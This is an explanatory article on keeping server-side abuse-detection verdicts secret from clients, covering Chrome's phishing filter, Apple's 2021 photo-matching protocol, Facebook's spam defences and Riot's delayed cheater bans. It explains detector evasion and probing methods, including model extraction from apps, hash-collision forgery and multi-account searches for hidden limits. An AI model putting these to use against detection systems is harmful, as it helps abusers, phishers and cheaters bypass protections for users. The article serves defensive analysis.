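# Hiding server-side detection results from clients so that attackers cannot test against them

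## How an attacker can question a two-stage detector

A two-stage detector looks for spam, malware, phishing pages or other abuse by classifying an item first with a model on the user's device and then with a private check on the operator's server. Operators keep the server's check secret so that abusers cannot design around it. This is hard because the sender can often see the check's effects, such as a blocked page, a deleted post or a closed account. An attacker who sends many items and watches what happens to each can gradually work out how the check behaves. Operators in photo matching, antivirus software, game anti-cheat, spam filtering and online censorship differ in how much they let the sender see.

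### One item, two classifiers

Google's browser Chrome has had a detector of this kind for years, and researchers have taken it apart more than once. In 2016 Liang, Su and colleagues, in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, described the phishing filter that Chrome ran on any page whose address was not already on a blocklist. The filter held 2,130 scoring rules, nearly all built from one to four features of the page's address, structure or wording. Each rule carried a weight, positive if its features suggested phishing and negative if they suggested a legitimate page. The browser added up the contributions of all the rules to get a total L, and converted that total to a score between 0 and 1:

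score = e^L / (1 + e^L)

A total of zero gives a score of exactly 0.5, which was the threshold. If a page scored lower, Chrome treated it as legitimate and did nothing more. If the page scored 0.5 or higher, Chrome sent its address to Google's Safe Browsing servers and blocked the page only if their response also identified it as phishing.

The first stage is the filter in the browser, and the second is the check at Google. The verdict is the second stage's decision about an item, whether or not anyone learns it.

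Google still divides the work this way. *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025) describes a feature in which Chrome runs Gemini Nano, a small language model stored on the device, when a page has certain triggers typical of scams. The model extracts signals such as the page's apparent intent. Safe Browsing combines these with other information about the site and returns a final verdict, and Chrome shows a full-page warning if the verdict is bad. Google runs a model on the device partly for speed, because it found that the average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes, so a server that has to visit the site itself is often too late. Another reason is that some sites show a harmless page to Google's crawlers and the real one to victims. In other applications, the usual reasons are privacy, since the user's data can stay on the phone, and the ability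 to work offline.

### Why the first stage counts as public

Anyone can install the app and study it. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, collected 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. Of those, 41% stored the model unencrypted in the app package. Where developers had encrypted it, the researchers ran the app and searched the phone's memory for the decrypted model, which has to be there while the phone is using it. They report extracting models from 66% of the protected apps this way. Many apps license the same models, so 18 extracted models covered 347 apps. The researchers deliberately kept their tools simple, and they regard the result as a lower bound.

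Those figures are several years old, and protection has become more elaborate since. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on phone-based AI, caution that custom encryption and unusual software frameworks can make a complete, reusable model difficult to recover. They still rank attacks on the stored model among the more practical ones, because the attacker controls the installation. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, reviewed 71 papers and found that half of the defences aim to stop theft of the model. None addresses inputs altered to fool it, though about a third of the attack papers concern such inputs.

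Partly hiding a detector's rules may do little to protect them, as Chrome's filter shows. Google had hashed the features in the rules, replacing each with a fingerprint that nobody can directly reverse. Liang and colleagues matched the fingerprints against large public collections of text and recovered 815 of the 1,009 features within about a dozen hours, which was enough to read 84.8% of the rules in full.

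An attacker who has a copy of the client's model can test as many variations of an item as he likes without anyone else seeing them. In a 2018 presentation on Windows Defender, Parikh, Stewart and Treit of Microsoft listed "silent" brute-force attacks as the drawback of models on the client, and "no private brute forcing" as an advantage of models in the cloud. An attacker can still experiment on a cloud model, but he has to send each variation to the operator.

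The second stage stays on the operator's machines. In *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing*, Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues (2024) studied Chrome's defences over three years by reading the source code and logging network traffic. They could describe the on-device models in detail, but could report only that classification also takes place on Google's servers, so an outsider who wants to know more has to experiment.

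### What the attacker can see

A probing oracle is a system that lets an attacker learn about a secret check by submitting test items and observing the visible outcomes. A visible outcome is anything the attacker can observe that depends on the check's verdict, even if nobody intended to reveal it. Each item submitted to learn from its outcome is a query, and a query chosen based on earlier outcomes is an adaptive query.

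An attacker can learn the detector's result most directly from an error message. A block, such as Chrome's warning page, or the removal of a post gives the same information. A ban comes later and is less informative, because it may result from several items together and the attacker may not know which one caused it. A spammer who also owns the receiving mailbox can infer detection when a message doesn't arrive. Response time can also reveal that an item looked suspicious if the server runs a slow check only on such items.

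An attacker can learn some results indirectly. When Google's servers confirm a phishing page, they add its address to a blocklist that Firefox, Safari and Opera also use, so the page's owner can learn the verdict from almost any browser, though he may have to wait. In an April 2023 experiment by Pourmohamad and colleagues, 10% of the undisguised test sites were on the list within an hour and 51% after seven days. A site missing from the list on the second day might have passed the check or might still be waiting for it.

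Outcomes also differ in how much they reveal. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), distinguishes attacks that use a model's confidence scores from attacks that use only its final decision. A score is far more useful to an attacker because it shows whether a small change helped, even if the item is still flagged. A yes-or-no answer, which machine-learning papers call a hard label, shows only whether the classifier accepted or flagged the item.

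The two possible answers to a query carry different risks for the attacker. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, call a query flagged if the classifier labels it as bad, regardless of what the item is. A misclassified photograph of a puppy can therefore be flagged, while a well-disguised pornographic image can go unflagged. Unflagged queries carry little risk because they look like ordinary use to the operator, but flagged ones may lead the operator to throttle, suspend or close the attacker's account.

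### When the secret stage stands in the way

How much an attacker gains from querying the second stage depends on how the operator combines the two stages. Some systems act only if both stages flag an item. Others also have the server screen items that the device let through, and act if either stage flags an item.

| First stage (device) | Second stage (server) | Result if both must flag | Result if either flag is enough |
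|---|---|---|---|
| flags | flags | caught | caught |
| flags | clears | passes | caught |
| clears | would flag | passes | caught |
| clears | clears | passes | passes |

When both stages must flag an item to block it, an item that gets past the device passes regardless of the server's verdict. The attacker has a copy of the device's model, so he can prepare the item in private without ever querying the secret stage. Liang and colleagues did this to Chrome's filter. They took 100 real phishing pages and used the recovered rules to add features that lowered the score or remove features that raised it. All 100 fell below the threshold, so the browser never consulted Google's servers about them, and hiding the server's verdict would have made no difference.

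Such a system therefore also cannot catch more than its first stage does. Pourmohamad and colleagues measured a detection rate of only 14% for Chrome's on-device phishing models. A server that only confirmed or rejected those models' flags could have reduced false alarms but could not have raised the detection rate.

In this arrangement, the secret stage instead guards against forged flags, which are harmless items that someone has altered so that the detector flags them, perhaps to get another person's account closed or to overwhelm human reviewers with false reports. A forger can test privately against a copy of the first stage, just as an evader can, but the forged item must then also fool a server check that the forger has never seen. Apple (2021) gave this protection as the purpose of a second, independent image comparison in its photo-matching design. The protection weakens if the server's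 verdicts leak.

Secrecy also helps against evasion when an attacker cannot get an item past the device without defeating its purpose. For example, a scam page that no longer asks for a password may pass the device's filter but earn nothing. The attacker might instead leave the page unchanged, let the device flag it, and try to get the server to clear it, which requires knowing something about the server.

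If a flag from either stage is enough, an evader must get past both, so knowledge of the secret stage becomes useful to every evader. Chrome had moved partly toward this design by 2023. Its on-device models could trigger a warning by themselves, and the server's blocklist covered pages those models had missed. This design makes forgery easier, because an attacker can raise a flag just by fooling the copied model. An operator can avoid that by making the server's verdict final for every item, whether or not the device flagged it. The device's result then hardly matters to evaders or forgers, and detection depends almost entirely on the secret check.

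The table treats the two stages as independent, but they may not be. Classifiers trained on similar data tend to learn similar boundaries, so an item made to fool one often fools another, which NIST calls transferability. One attack covered in the survey by Huang and colleagues started from public models resembling the ones inside Android apps and succeeded against 38 of 53 apps. If the server's check is just a larger version of the model on the device, a copy of the first stage gives the attacker a rough guide to the second before they send any query.

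### Three things an attacker may want

The attacker's least ambitious goal is to get one item through. Lowd and Meek (2005) defined this goal precisely in *Adversarial Learning*. The attacker starts with an ideal item, such as the spam message that sells best, and every change makes it less useful to him. He wants the most useful version that the filter accepts, and he can submit versions to see whether each is accepted. He doesn't need to know how the filter treats other mail. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) proved that, for a broad family of classifiers, he can get close to the best accepted version without reconstructing the classifier's boundary.

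A general weakness, which lets the same change work on many items, is more useful to an attacker because the change can be reused. Researchers found one in the antivirus product Cylance, which used a neural network to sort programs into malicious and benign. According to CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, simple alterations got about 85% of the malicious files tested past the product, while the company measured 50% in its own tests. Even at the lower rate, an attacker could make half of an existing stock of malicious programs usable again without rewriting them.

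The attacker's largest goal is a surrogate model, an approximate copy of the hidden classifier. Building one from the classifier's answers is called model extraction. With a good enough copy, the attacker can go back to experimenting in private, which the secret second stage was meant to prevent. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) describes a case involving the company's email security product, which wrote spam scores into message headers. A published vulnerability notice warned that anyone who collected enough of these scores could train a copy of the model and use it to write emails that scored well. Proofpoint replied that customers commonly run the engine together with another scoring service, so a copy of it would not reproduce the whole defence. Even so, the headers revealed an unusual amount of information, since they gave scores where delivery or non-delivery alone would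 have given one bit.

NIST lists the Cylance and Proofpoint cases as demonstrations by researchers, with no resulting attacks in the wild. Its example of real attacks comes from 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. Researchers found that someone had altered 100 of these pages to evade the detector, using simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring an image. People who work this way either want to get one item past the detector or have found a modest general weakness in it. Defences designed to make it harder to build a surrogate may do little to stop them.

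### Finding a hidden limit in ten answers

An attacker can quickly find a secret limit from yes-or-no answers. Suppose a mail service refuses any batch with more messages than a secret limit, which is a whole number between 1 and 1,000. The sender learns only whether the service accepted the batch. The sender tries a batch size in the middle of the range, discards the half that the answer rules out, and repeats with the remaining half.

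| Query | Batch size | Answer | Limit must lie in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 501 | refused | 1–500 |
| 2 | 251 | refused | 1–250 |
| 3 | 126 | accepted | 126–250 |
| 4 | 189 | refused | 126–188 |
| 5 | 158 | refused | 126–157 |
| 6 | 142 | refused | 126–141 |
| 7 | 134 | accepted | 134–141 |
| 8 | 138 | refused | 134–137 |
| 9 | 136 | accepted | 136–137 |
| 10 | 137 | accepted | 137 |

Ten queries are enough to find any limit in the range, because ten halvings can distinguish 2^10 = 1,024 possibilities. Widening the range to a million would add only ten more queries, so an operator gains little by choosing the limit from a larger set. More detailed responses would reveal the limit sooner. If the first refusal had included how far the batch was over the limit, which was 364 messages, the attacker would have needed only one query.

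Six of the ten queries in the table were refused. If the sender lost an account with each refusal, he might prefer to start with a batch of one and increase it by one each time. He would then need 138 queries but get only one refusal. Debenedetti and colleagues compare this trade-off to a well-known puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, with only a few eggs to break.

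Real classifiers weigh thousands of features, and halving finds only one point on the boundary, on the line between an item that fails and one that passes. Lowd and Meek showed that an attacker who repeats the search feature by feature can recover the weights of a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features, as long as the features vary continuously. For a spam filter that only registers which words are present, they proved that finding even the signs of the weights can be computationally intractable. The attacker can still find a message that passes with at most twice the smallest possible number of changes. Attacks on image classifiers repeat the halving in many directions to find where the boundary is closest to the attacker's item. The first such attack to rely on decisions alone needed more than 100,000 queries, according to Debenedetti and colleagues, while NIST says recent methods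 typically need fewer than 1,000.

This search assumes that the sender receives answers, that they are true, and that the secret does not change during the search. If the mail service had pretended to accept the first batch but secretly discarded it, the sender would have searched between 501 and 1,000, received nine refusals in a row, and wrongly settled on 501. He might well have found nine refusals suspicious and started again.

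### Four ways to respond

Operators and researchers have drawn four different conclusions from this.

- Never show the result: if no outcome that depends on the verdict reaches the attacker, he has no oracle, and Apple's design went so far as to keep the match result from the user's own device.
- Show it late, in part or falsely: the operator still acts on abuse, but the attacker cannot tell which item caused the action, or cannot trust what he sees.
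- Make each query costly and traceable: the answers stay visible, and the operator relies on account penalties, fees, limits and monitoring to stop the attacker before he has collected enough of them.
- Accept that the check will be learned: secrecy only buys time, and the operator does better to change the check often or to build one that still works when attackers understand it.

Much of the disagreement between these views is about facts. Hiding an outcome from the sender achieves little if the sender also controls the receiving account, and it is unclear how often an operator can prevent that. Penalties deter attackers only if new accounts are expensive and careful querying cannot avoid most of the flags. Monitoring and selective deception both require the server to distinguish someone who is probing from an honest user with odd habits. Hiding decisions also harms honest users, who cannot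 correct or appeal a verdict they are never told about, and in some places they have a legal right to be told.

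## The case for never telling the client: Apple's 2021 photo-matching design

The most thorough way to protect a secret check is to hide every outcome from the attacker. Apple published the fullest design of this kind in August 2021, as part of a plan to find known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) among photos stored in iCloud. Apple never launched it, but the documents remain useful because they include a mathematical argument that the user's phone cannot determine whether a photo matched, even if the user has full control of the phone.

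*The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) explains why the client must not learn the server's result in a remark headed "No client output". If the client could see the result, an attacker could repeatedly add test items to the client's photos, check whether the number of matches changed, and work out which images were on the server's list. The paper therefore requires everything the server sends to the client to be independent of the result.

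According to Educated Guesswork's *Overview of Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning*, a commentary by the security engineer Eric Rescorla, an attacker who knew which images were on the list could avoid storing them or alter them until they no longer matched. The attacker could also use forged flags to get other people investigated.

### A comparison whose result the phone cannot read

Apple's design compared images by perceptual hash, a short string of bits that stays the same when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. In Apple's version, NeuralHash, a neural network reduces the picture to 128 numbers, and 96 yes-or-no tests on those numbers give a 96-bit hash. Child safety organisations would supply the hashes of known abuse images, and Apple would use only those submitted by at least two organisations under different governments.

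Apple used private set intersection (PSI), a type of protocol that finds the items two lists have in common without revealing the rest. In Apple's version, only Apple gets the result. With a readable list of hashes on each phone, the owner could have checked any photo against it, and if the phone had sent Apple the hash of every photo, Apple would have learned something about all of them.

The protocol uses an elliptic curve, a set of points that can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. H(x) is the point that corresponds to a hash x. Apple multiplies H(x) by a secret number α and stores the result, αH(x), in a table at a position that depends on x. It fills the empty positions with random points and ships the same table to every phone as part of the operating system. It also publishes L = αG, where G is a standard starting point on the curve.

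When a photo with hash y is about to go to iCloud, the phone looks up the point P at y's position in the table. It then picks two random numbers, β and γ, and computes:

Q = βH(y) + γG

S = βP + γL

The phone derives an encryption key from S and uses it to lock a small package called a safety voucher. It sends the voucher to Apple with Q, and keeps S to itself. Apple's server multiplies Q by α. If the photo's hash is on the list, then P = αH(y), and so

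αQ = αβH(y) + αγG = βP + γL = S

The server therefore computes the same key and can open the voucher. If the hash is not on the list, P is either a random point or the entry for some other image, so αQ and S are unrelated and the server cannot open the voucher. The full protocol looks up two positions for each photo, at most one of which gives the server a working key.

An example with small whole numbers in place of the points shows why the phone can't tell whether a photo matched. Let G = 1, α = 7 and H(y) = 5, so that L = 7. If the photo is on the list, its table entry is 7 × 5 = 35. With β = 3 and γ = 4, the phone gets Q = 19 and S = 133, and the server gets 7 × 19 = 133. If the entry had been a random 36, the phone would have got S = 136, and the server could not have opened the voucher with its 133. The phone does the same arithmetic in both cases, and it can't tell from either 133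 or 136 whether the photo matched. With ordinary numbers, the phone's owner could find α by dividing L by G. Apple used an elliptic curve because there is no easy way to do that division on one.

Bhowmick and colleagues proved that a malicious client learns only the size of the list. Their proof compares the real table with one made of random points. If a client could extract anything more from the real table, an attacker could use that client to tell the two tables apart, which would solve a problem that much of modern cryptography depends on. In *A Review of the Cryptography Behind the Apple PSI System*, an outside assessment that Apple published, Pinkas (2021) considered solving that problem infeasible with the technology of the time. Rescorla suspected that a quantum computer could recover α, and with it the list.

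Apple's design goes further than hiding the second stage. Anyone who copied Chrome's phishing filter could run it privately and see its result. A copy of Apple's first stage would contain only the hash function and an unreadable table, because the comparison finishes on Apple's servers. The upload doesn't reveal the result either. The phone sends a voucher with every photo, all vouchers are the same length, and the server never replies to them, as Decentralized Thoughts (2021) explained.

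### Why thirty matches

Each voucher contained a second encrypted package, so opening the voucher did not yet let Apple see the photo. The package held the photo's hash and a "visual derivative", such as a low-resolution copy. The voucher also held one share of the key to that package. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) gives the example of a secret split into a thousand shares with a threshold of ten. Any ten shares can rebuild the secret, but nine reveal nothing. Apple planned to start with a threshold of 30 matching photos, and its servers could open the inner packages only once an account had exceeded it. All of a user's devices would use the same key, so matches on a phone and a laptop would count together.

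Apple chose a threshold of 30 matches to keep accidental matches from exposing an innocent user. It had found 3 false matches when it compared 100 million photographs that were not CSAM against the hash list, and none in a separate test on about 500,000 images of adult pornography. To set the threshold, Apple assumed a higher error rate, in which NeuralHash would wrongly match one photo in a million. It called this a safety margin of two orders of magnitude, although the assumed rate is only about 33 times the measured one. Under that assumption, it set the threshold so that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion.

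At the assumed rate, a library of 10,000 photos would contain 0.01 false matches on average. If errors on different photos are independent, a library would need roughly six million photos before the chance of more than 30 false matches reached one in a trillion.

The weak point is the assumption that errors are independent, because people take many similar pictures and a hash that fails on one may fail on the next. Bhowmick and colleagues noted that separately imported copies of one image would count separately towards the threshold, and left this to a mechanism outside the protocol. In a critique hosted by Open Privacy, the privacy researcher Sarah Jamie Lewis objected that outsiders knew nothing about the 100 million test photos and that NeuralHash might work differently on different kinds of images.

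### Decoys that hide a count from Apple

Some of the vouchers were fakes, which Apple called synthetic vouchers. They were there to keep information from Apple, not to confuse people probing the system.

Without synthetic vouchers, Apple's servers could have counted the vouchers that opened and learned, for example, that a user had four matching photos. Apple had promised to learn nothing about users below the threshold. The phone would therefore, with a certain probability, replace a real voucher with a synthetic one containing only noise. To make one, the phone ignores the table and computes Q = βG and S = βL. Because αQ always equals S for these values, the outer layer always opens on the server, as it would for a real match. The share inside is a dummy that corresponds to no photo and does not count towards the threshold.

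Decentralized Thoughts gave the example of an account with 95 vouchers that open, 25 from real matches and 70 synthetic. The server cannot tell them apart, and 25 real shares are too few to rebuild the key. If there are more than 30 real matches, a mathematical relation among their vouchers lets the server pick them out and discard the synthetic ones.

The phone makes the synthetic vouchers that serve as decoys, so an attacker who controlled the phone would know which they were and could not be misled by them. They also would not help him learn which of the remaining vouchers match, since the phone cannot determine that. The result stays hidden from him because the table is blinded and the server sends no reply.

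The decoys may also have hidden less from Apple than the company suggested. Rescorla noted that a server that knew how often phones produced decoys could estimate the number of real matches. In the example above, if phones generated decoys at random and averaged 70 per account, a total of 95 would be about three standard deviations above average. Apple could then reasonably suspect that the account held some real matches. Lewis, in *A Closer Look at Fuzzy Threshold PSI (ftPSI-AD)*, complained that Apple never quantified the uncertainty it promised. She also found that an update to the table could expose a decoy. If a phone sent vouchers for the same photo before and after the update, a decoy would open both times, but a real match might open only once. This is because each table omits a few entries at random. These weaknesses affect the user's privacy from Apple, but do not help anyone probe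 the server.

### The second hash and the human reviewer

The one-in-a-trillion figure covers only accidental matches. Someone who can deliberately make one harmless picture with the same hash as a listed image can make 31. In a second commentary, Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning*, Rescorla observed that the calculation "doesn't work at all" against such an attacker.

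To catch forged flags, Apple planned a further check on its servers. Once an account exceeded the threshold, the servers would compare the visual derivatives with the known images again, using a second perceptual hash independent of NeuralHash. If the second hash confirmed the matches, Apple's reviewers would look at the derivatives. If they saw CSAM, they would disable the account and report the user to a child safety organisation (in the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, or NCMEC). The user could appeal. If the reviewers saw harmless pictures, they would leave the account open and refer the case to Apple's engineers.

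Rescorla argued that the second hash had to be secret as well as independent, since a forger who had both hashes might make an image that matched both. Keeping it on the server made it harder to steal. If it leaked anyway, Apple could switch to a new hash without changing the software on anyone's phone.

Like any check that only confirms or rejects the device's flags, the second hash offered no protection against evasion.

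### At most one answer per account

The proof covers the messages between the phone and the server. It does not cover the closing of an account, which depends on the server's result and is the one outcome that Apple's design let users see. Pinkas carefully wrote that users get "no direct feedback", which does not rule out this indirect kind.

| What happened on Apple's side | What the user would see |
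|---|---|
| No photo matched | Nothing |
| Some photos matched, but no more than 30 | Nothing |
| More than 30 matched, and the second hash rejected them | Nothing |
| The second hash confirmed them, and the reviewer found them harmless | Nothing |
| The reviewer confirmed them | Apple closes the account |

An outsider could thus get at most one yes-or-no answer from each account. That answer would usually provide much less than one bit of information, because it provides a full bit only if both outcomes were equally likely beforehand. If the outsider had put the chance of closure at 1%, the answer would provide 0.08 of a bit on average. The mail service in the earlier example gave ten answers to a single sender, but getting ten from Apple's design would take at least ten accounts, and every closure would come with a report to a child safety organisation.

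The answer would also be vague. A closure would mean that more than 30 photos had matched and that both the second hash and a human reviewer had confirmed the matches, but it would not show which photos were responsible. An open account could mean any of the outcomes in the first four rows of the table, or that Apple had not checked yet. Bhowmick and colleagues suggested that the server might process possible matches "say, once a week", and human review would add a further delay, so the date of a closure might reveal only a little about when the account crossed the threshold.

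A forger would learn even less. His account would stay open if the second hash rejected his harmless pictures. It would also stay open if they fooled the second hash, because the reviewer would see that they were harmless. Unless the reviewer made a mistake, the forger could not tell these two cases apart, so he could not find out whether he was making progress against the secret hash. This is the strongest argument for the design, because the second hash was meant to stop forgers.

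This secrecy had two drawbacks. Apple would have known nothing definite about an account with 30 or fewer matches, however serious the images. An innocent user whose photos were sent to a reviewer would never have been told, which matters where the law gives people a right to know.

Apple could also withhold the result from the client because its check was not urgent. The photo would go into storage whether or not it matched, and closing the account a week later would serve the purpose nearly as well. Chrome cannot hide a phishing warning from the attacker without also hiding it from the victim. Apple's protocol also only checks items against a fixed list. It cannot run a secret classifier on new material, which most spam filters and antivirus products need to do.

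The design also did not force a phone to take part honestly. Bhowmick and colleagues did not require the protocol to give a correct result when the client is malicious, because such a client can always hide some of its data. Rescorla explained that Apple relied on its control over the software on its devices. Someone who tampered with a phone could corrupt Apple's result but could not see it.

### What the extraction of NeuralHash exposed

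The on-phone part of the design became public almost at once. MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (18 August 2021) reported that a developer, Asuhariet Yvgar, had found NeuralHash in iOS 14.3, which was already in use on iPhones, and had rebuilt it as a program that anyone could run. Another user soon produced a collision (two different images with the same hash).

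Apple replied that this was a generic version, not the final one. According to 9to5Mac, it also said it had never meant NeuralHash to be secret. That fits Apple's earlier documents, in which it invited researchers to inspect the code and relied on the second hash and the reviewers to protect against forgery. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have collisions too.

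Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, measured how easy forgery was. They extracted the neural network and the 96 tests from a Mac. They did not have Apple's list in readable form, so they used the hashes of 20,580 dog photographs instead. They tried to alter 10,000 unrelated images so that each had the same hash as one of the dog photographs, and succeeded with about 90% of them. The changes were sometimes conspicuous but often hard to notice. They also found that slight changes could give an image a different hash, which would prevent a match. As with Chrome's filter, hiding the server's result does not prevent this kind of evasion.

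The extraction did not reveal Apple's secret number α, the hashes on the list, the second hash or whether any photo had matched. A forger would still have needed the hashes of listed images, but Struppek and colleagues noted that someone who already had such images could compute the hashes, so the secrecy of the list was only a partial obstacle. Nicholas Weaver, another researcher quoted by MacRumors, thought that even a successful forger could only "annoy Apple's response team with garbage images" until Apple filtered them out.

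Schneier (2021), in *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered*, wrote that Apple seemed to have thought about the cryptography without considering how attackers would treat the system as a whole. The criticism is fair for NeuralHash, which was easy to fool. It is harder to apply to the second hash and the human review. Apple had described both in the same month as a defence against this kind of attack, and nobody outside Apple could test either of them.

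### Apple dropped the plan before launch

Apple postponed the feature on 3 September 2021, after privacy advocates had warned that the same technology could be used to look for other kinds of content (Fortune, 2021). In December 2022 Apple said that it had "decided to not move forward with our previously proposed CSAM detection tool" (KSL NewsRadio, *Apple abandons controversial plan to check iOS devices and iCloud photos*). EFF, a digital-rights group that had campaigned against the plan, reported the same month that Apple had officially dropped it. TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023) published part of a letter in which Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, confirmed that the company would not proceed with the "hybrid client-server approach".

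The decision came up again in a lawsuit by two women who said images of their childhood abuse had circulated on iCloud for years. They accused Apple of choosing not to use available technology to find such material. BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026) reported in July that the judge had dismissed the case and said protecting children was a matter for lawmakers. According to 凤凰网's *美国法院裁定苹果无需为iCloud用户上传内容担责* (2026), Apple had told the court that it gave up NeuralHash to avoid risks to users' security and privacy.

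Apple's stated reasons for cancelling the design were users' privacy and security. They did not include anyone having worked out the hidden check, so the cancellation is not evidence that withholding results fails. Because the design never faced real attackers, nobody knows how often forged photos would have reached Apple's reviewers or what people could have learned by comparing closed accounts.

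## The case for late, partial or false answers

Apple could keep its result from the user because nothing urgent depended on it. Most operators have to act on what they find, and the abuser can often see them do it. A social network has to keep a phishing message away from its target, and a games company has to remove cheaters from matches. These operators can still delay when the abuser sees the result, show him only part of it, or in some cases show him a false one. Those that do so argue that a check stays useful for longer if attackers learn about it slowly or are misled about it.

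### Facebook's cycle of attack and defence

Facebook set out this reasoning in 2011 in *Facebook Immune System*, a paper by Stein, Chen and Mangla. The paper describes the software that then checked everything users did on the site, about 25 billion actions a day. It divides the contest with phishers and spammers into four phases, which repeat indefinitely.

| Phase | What is happening | Who controls it | Facebook's aim |
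|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Abuse is spreading and Facebook has not noticed | Attacker | Shorten |
| Detect | Facebook has noticed and is preparing a response | Attacker | Shorten |
| Defence | The response works and the attacker has not noticed | Facebook | Lengthen |
| Mutate | The attacker has noticed and is changing the attack | Facebook | Lengthen |

The aim is to make attacks unprofitable. Suppose an attack runs for 10 hours before Facebook stops it, and the attacker then needs another 10 hours to notice and adapt. He makes money half the time. If Facebook can stretch the second period to 90 hours, he makes money only a tenth of the time, even though Facebook detects him no sooner. He also wastes effort during that period sending messages that reach nobody.

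Facebook lengthened the defence phase by "obscuring responses". A suspected phisher could still see his own phishing messages, but other people, including the intended victim, could not. This protected the victim at once, and the phisher saw what he would have seen if the messages had gone through. Stein and colleagues also wrote of subverting "attack canaries", presumably test messages that an attacker sends to check that his method still works. A sample rule in the paper has a similar effect. It moves a message to the recipient's spam folder if the message contains a link and scores badly on two classifiers, one for fake accounts and one for bad web addresses. The sender cannot see that folder unless he also controls the receiving account.

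Hiding the response delays when attackers start to adapt. To slow them down once they had started, and so lengthen the mutate phase, Facebook relied on features that are hard to change. Phishers had got past an early text filter by adding punctuation, HTML tags and images to their messages, which took almost no effort. When Facebook began to use the senders' IP addresses as well, the phishers had to route their traffic through networks of hijacked computers.

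Facebook could not delay every response, because phishers used each stolen account to reach the victim's friends, and an attack could grow exponentially within hours. In one campaign that Stein and colleagues charted, the number of messages fell only after the system detected the attack in its eighth hour. They wrote that Facebook could delay or batch some responses, and Stein's slides from the same year, *Protecting the Graph*, list "asynchronous actions" alongside blocks and password resets. But Facebook had to make many decisions in under 50 milliseconds, while the user was still acting. Chat is live, users understand a block on an unwanted friend request better if it appears as they send the request, and some actions would overload the site if they went through.

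Facebook was also open about its response with some users. Some of the unwanted messages came from real people who sent friend requests to strangers or passed on chain letters, often without knowing that others minded. Facebook told these users what they were doing wrong, and Stein and colleagues reported that this substantially improved behaviour around friend requests. The policy depends on telling such users apart from phishers, because a warning helps someone who is willing to change, but a phisher would use it to improve his next attempt.

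The paper gives no measurement of how much longer phishers took to adapt when Facebook hid its response. It is therefore good evidence of what a large operator believed and did, but weaker evidence of how well hiding the response worked.

### Why Riot Games waits before banning cheaters

Hiding detection is harder for Riot Games, which makes the online games VALORANT and League of Legends, than it was for Facebook. A phishing message can be hidden from the victim while the sender still sees it, but a cheater is playing live against other people and knows if Riot removes him. A company could in principle let cheaters keep playing in separate matches. A Riot anti-cheat developer who writes as mirageofpenguins called this idea of a "Cheater's Island" amusing, but said the company preferred its engineers to spend their time preventing cheats.

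Riot instead delays many of its bans. Chavez, a data engineer on the same team, explained why in the 2024 article *Vanguard x VALORANT*. Vanguard, Riot's anti-cheat software, often detects a cheater as soon as he enters a game. If Riot banned him immediately, the cheat's developer could change one thing, test the cheat on a new account, and repeat until he found what Vanguard was detecting. He could then sell a corrected version as undetected. Chavez expected Riot to catch that version eventually too, and claimed only that delaying bans slows the developer down and keeps each detection method useful for longer.

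Riot's experience with fast and obvious bans supports this. In 2023 its engineers hid traps in the League of Legends client that only cheating software would trigger. According to mirageofpenguins, each trap worked only once, because cheaters examined the resulting bans and soon found it. When VALORANT came to consoles in June 2024, Riot issued its first bans within hours. Chavez reported that cheaters were already trying to adapt that first weekend. Neither case is a controlled comparison, since nobody knows how long the same methods would have lasted if Riot had waited.

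In 2024 mirageofpenguins reported in */dev* that the average League of Legends cheater had once played more than 45 games before Riot acted, and that the number fell to fewer than 10 after Vanguard replaced an older system. The remaining delay was "mostly deliberate". Much of the earlier delay was not deliberate, because Riot could change its detections only when it updated the game. Vanguard removed that constraint, and Riot still chose to keep some delay, though far less than before.

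Riot has to balance two aims, so it did not choose a longer delay. It wants to remove cheaters after as few games as possible, and to recognise each new cheat, or new version of an old one, within as few days as possible. Quick bans help with the first aim but hurt the second, because they prompt cheat developers to release new versions sooner, which Riot then has to find.

Cheating fell after Vanguard arrived. Riot banned more than 175,000 League accounts in under three months, and the share of ranked games with a cheater using automation fell to about 1 in 200. But mirageofpenguins credited much of the immediate drop to features that stop cheats from running. The figures show that cheating can be rare even with a short deliberate delay, but not how much the delay contributed.

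Delaying a ban harms other players. League of Legends matches have ten players, so a cheater who plays nine games before his ban plays with or against up to 81 other people. In VALORANT's ranked games, those who lose to him also lose ranking points. Chavez acknowledged this and described Ranked Rollback, a feature then in development that would return the lost points once Riot had banned the cheater. Riot also hoped to do the same eventually in League of Legends. Returning points makes delay easier to justify, although it cannot give players back the time they spent on a spoiled match.

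### What delay costs an attacker

Suppose the mail service with a secret limit between 1 and 1,000 now accepts every batch without comment, and waits until the first of the following month to close accounts that went over the limit. A sender who uses one account at a time gets one answer a month and needs ten to find the limit, so the delay makes the search take ten months.

He can speed this up by using several accounts. With nine, he can test nine batch sizes in the same month, which divides the range into ten parts. If the limit is 137, as before, and he tries 101, 201 and so on up to 901, only the first account survives, so the limit is between 101 and 200. In the second month he tries 111, 121 and so on up to 191, which narrows it to between 131 and 140. In the third month he tries every size from 132 to 140 and finds the limit, having used 27 accounts in total.

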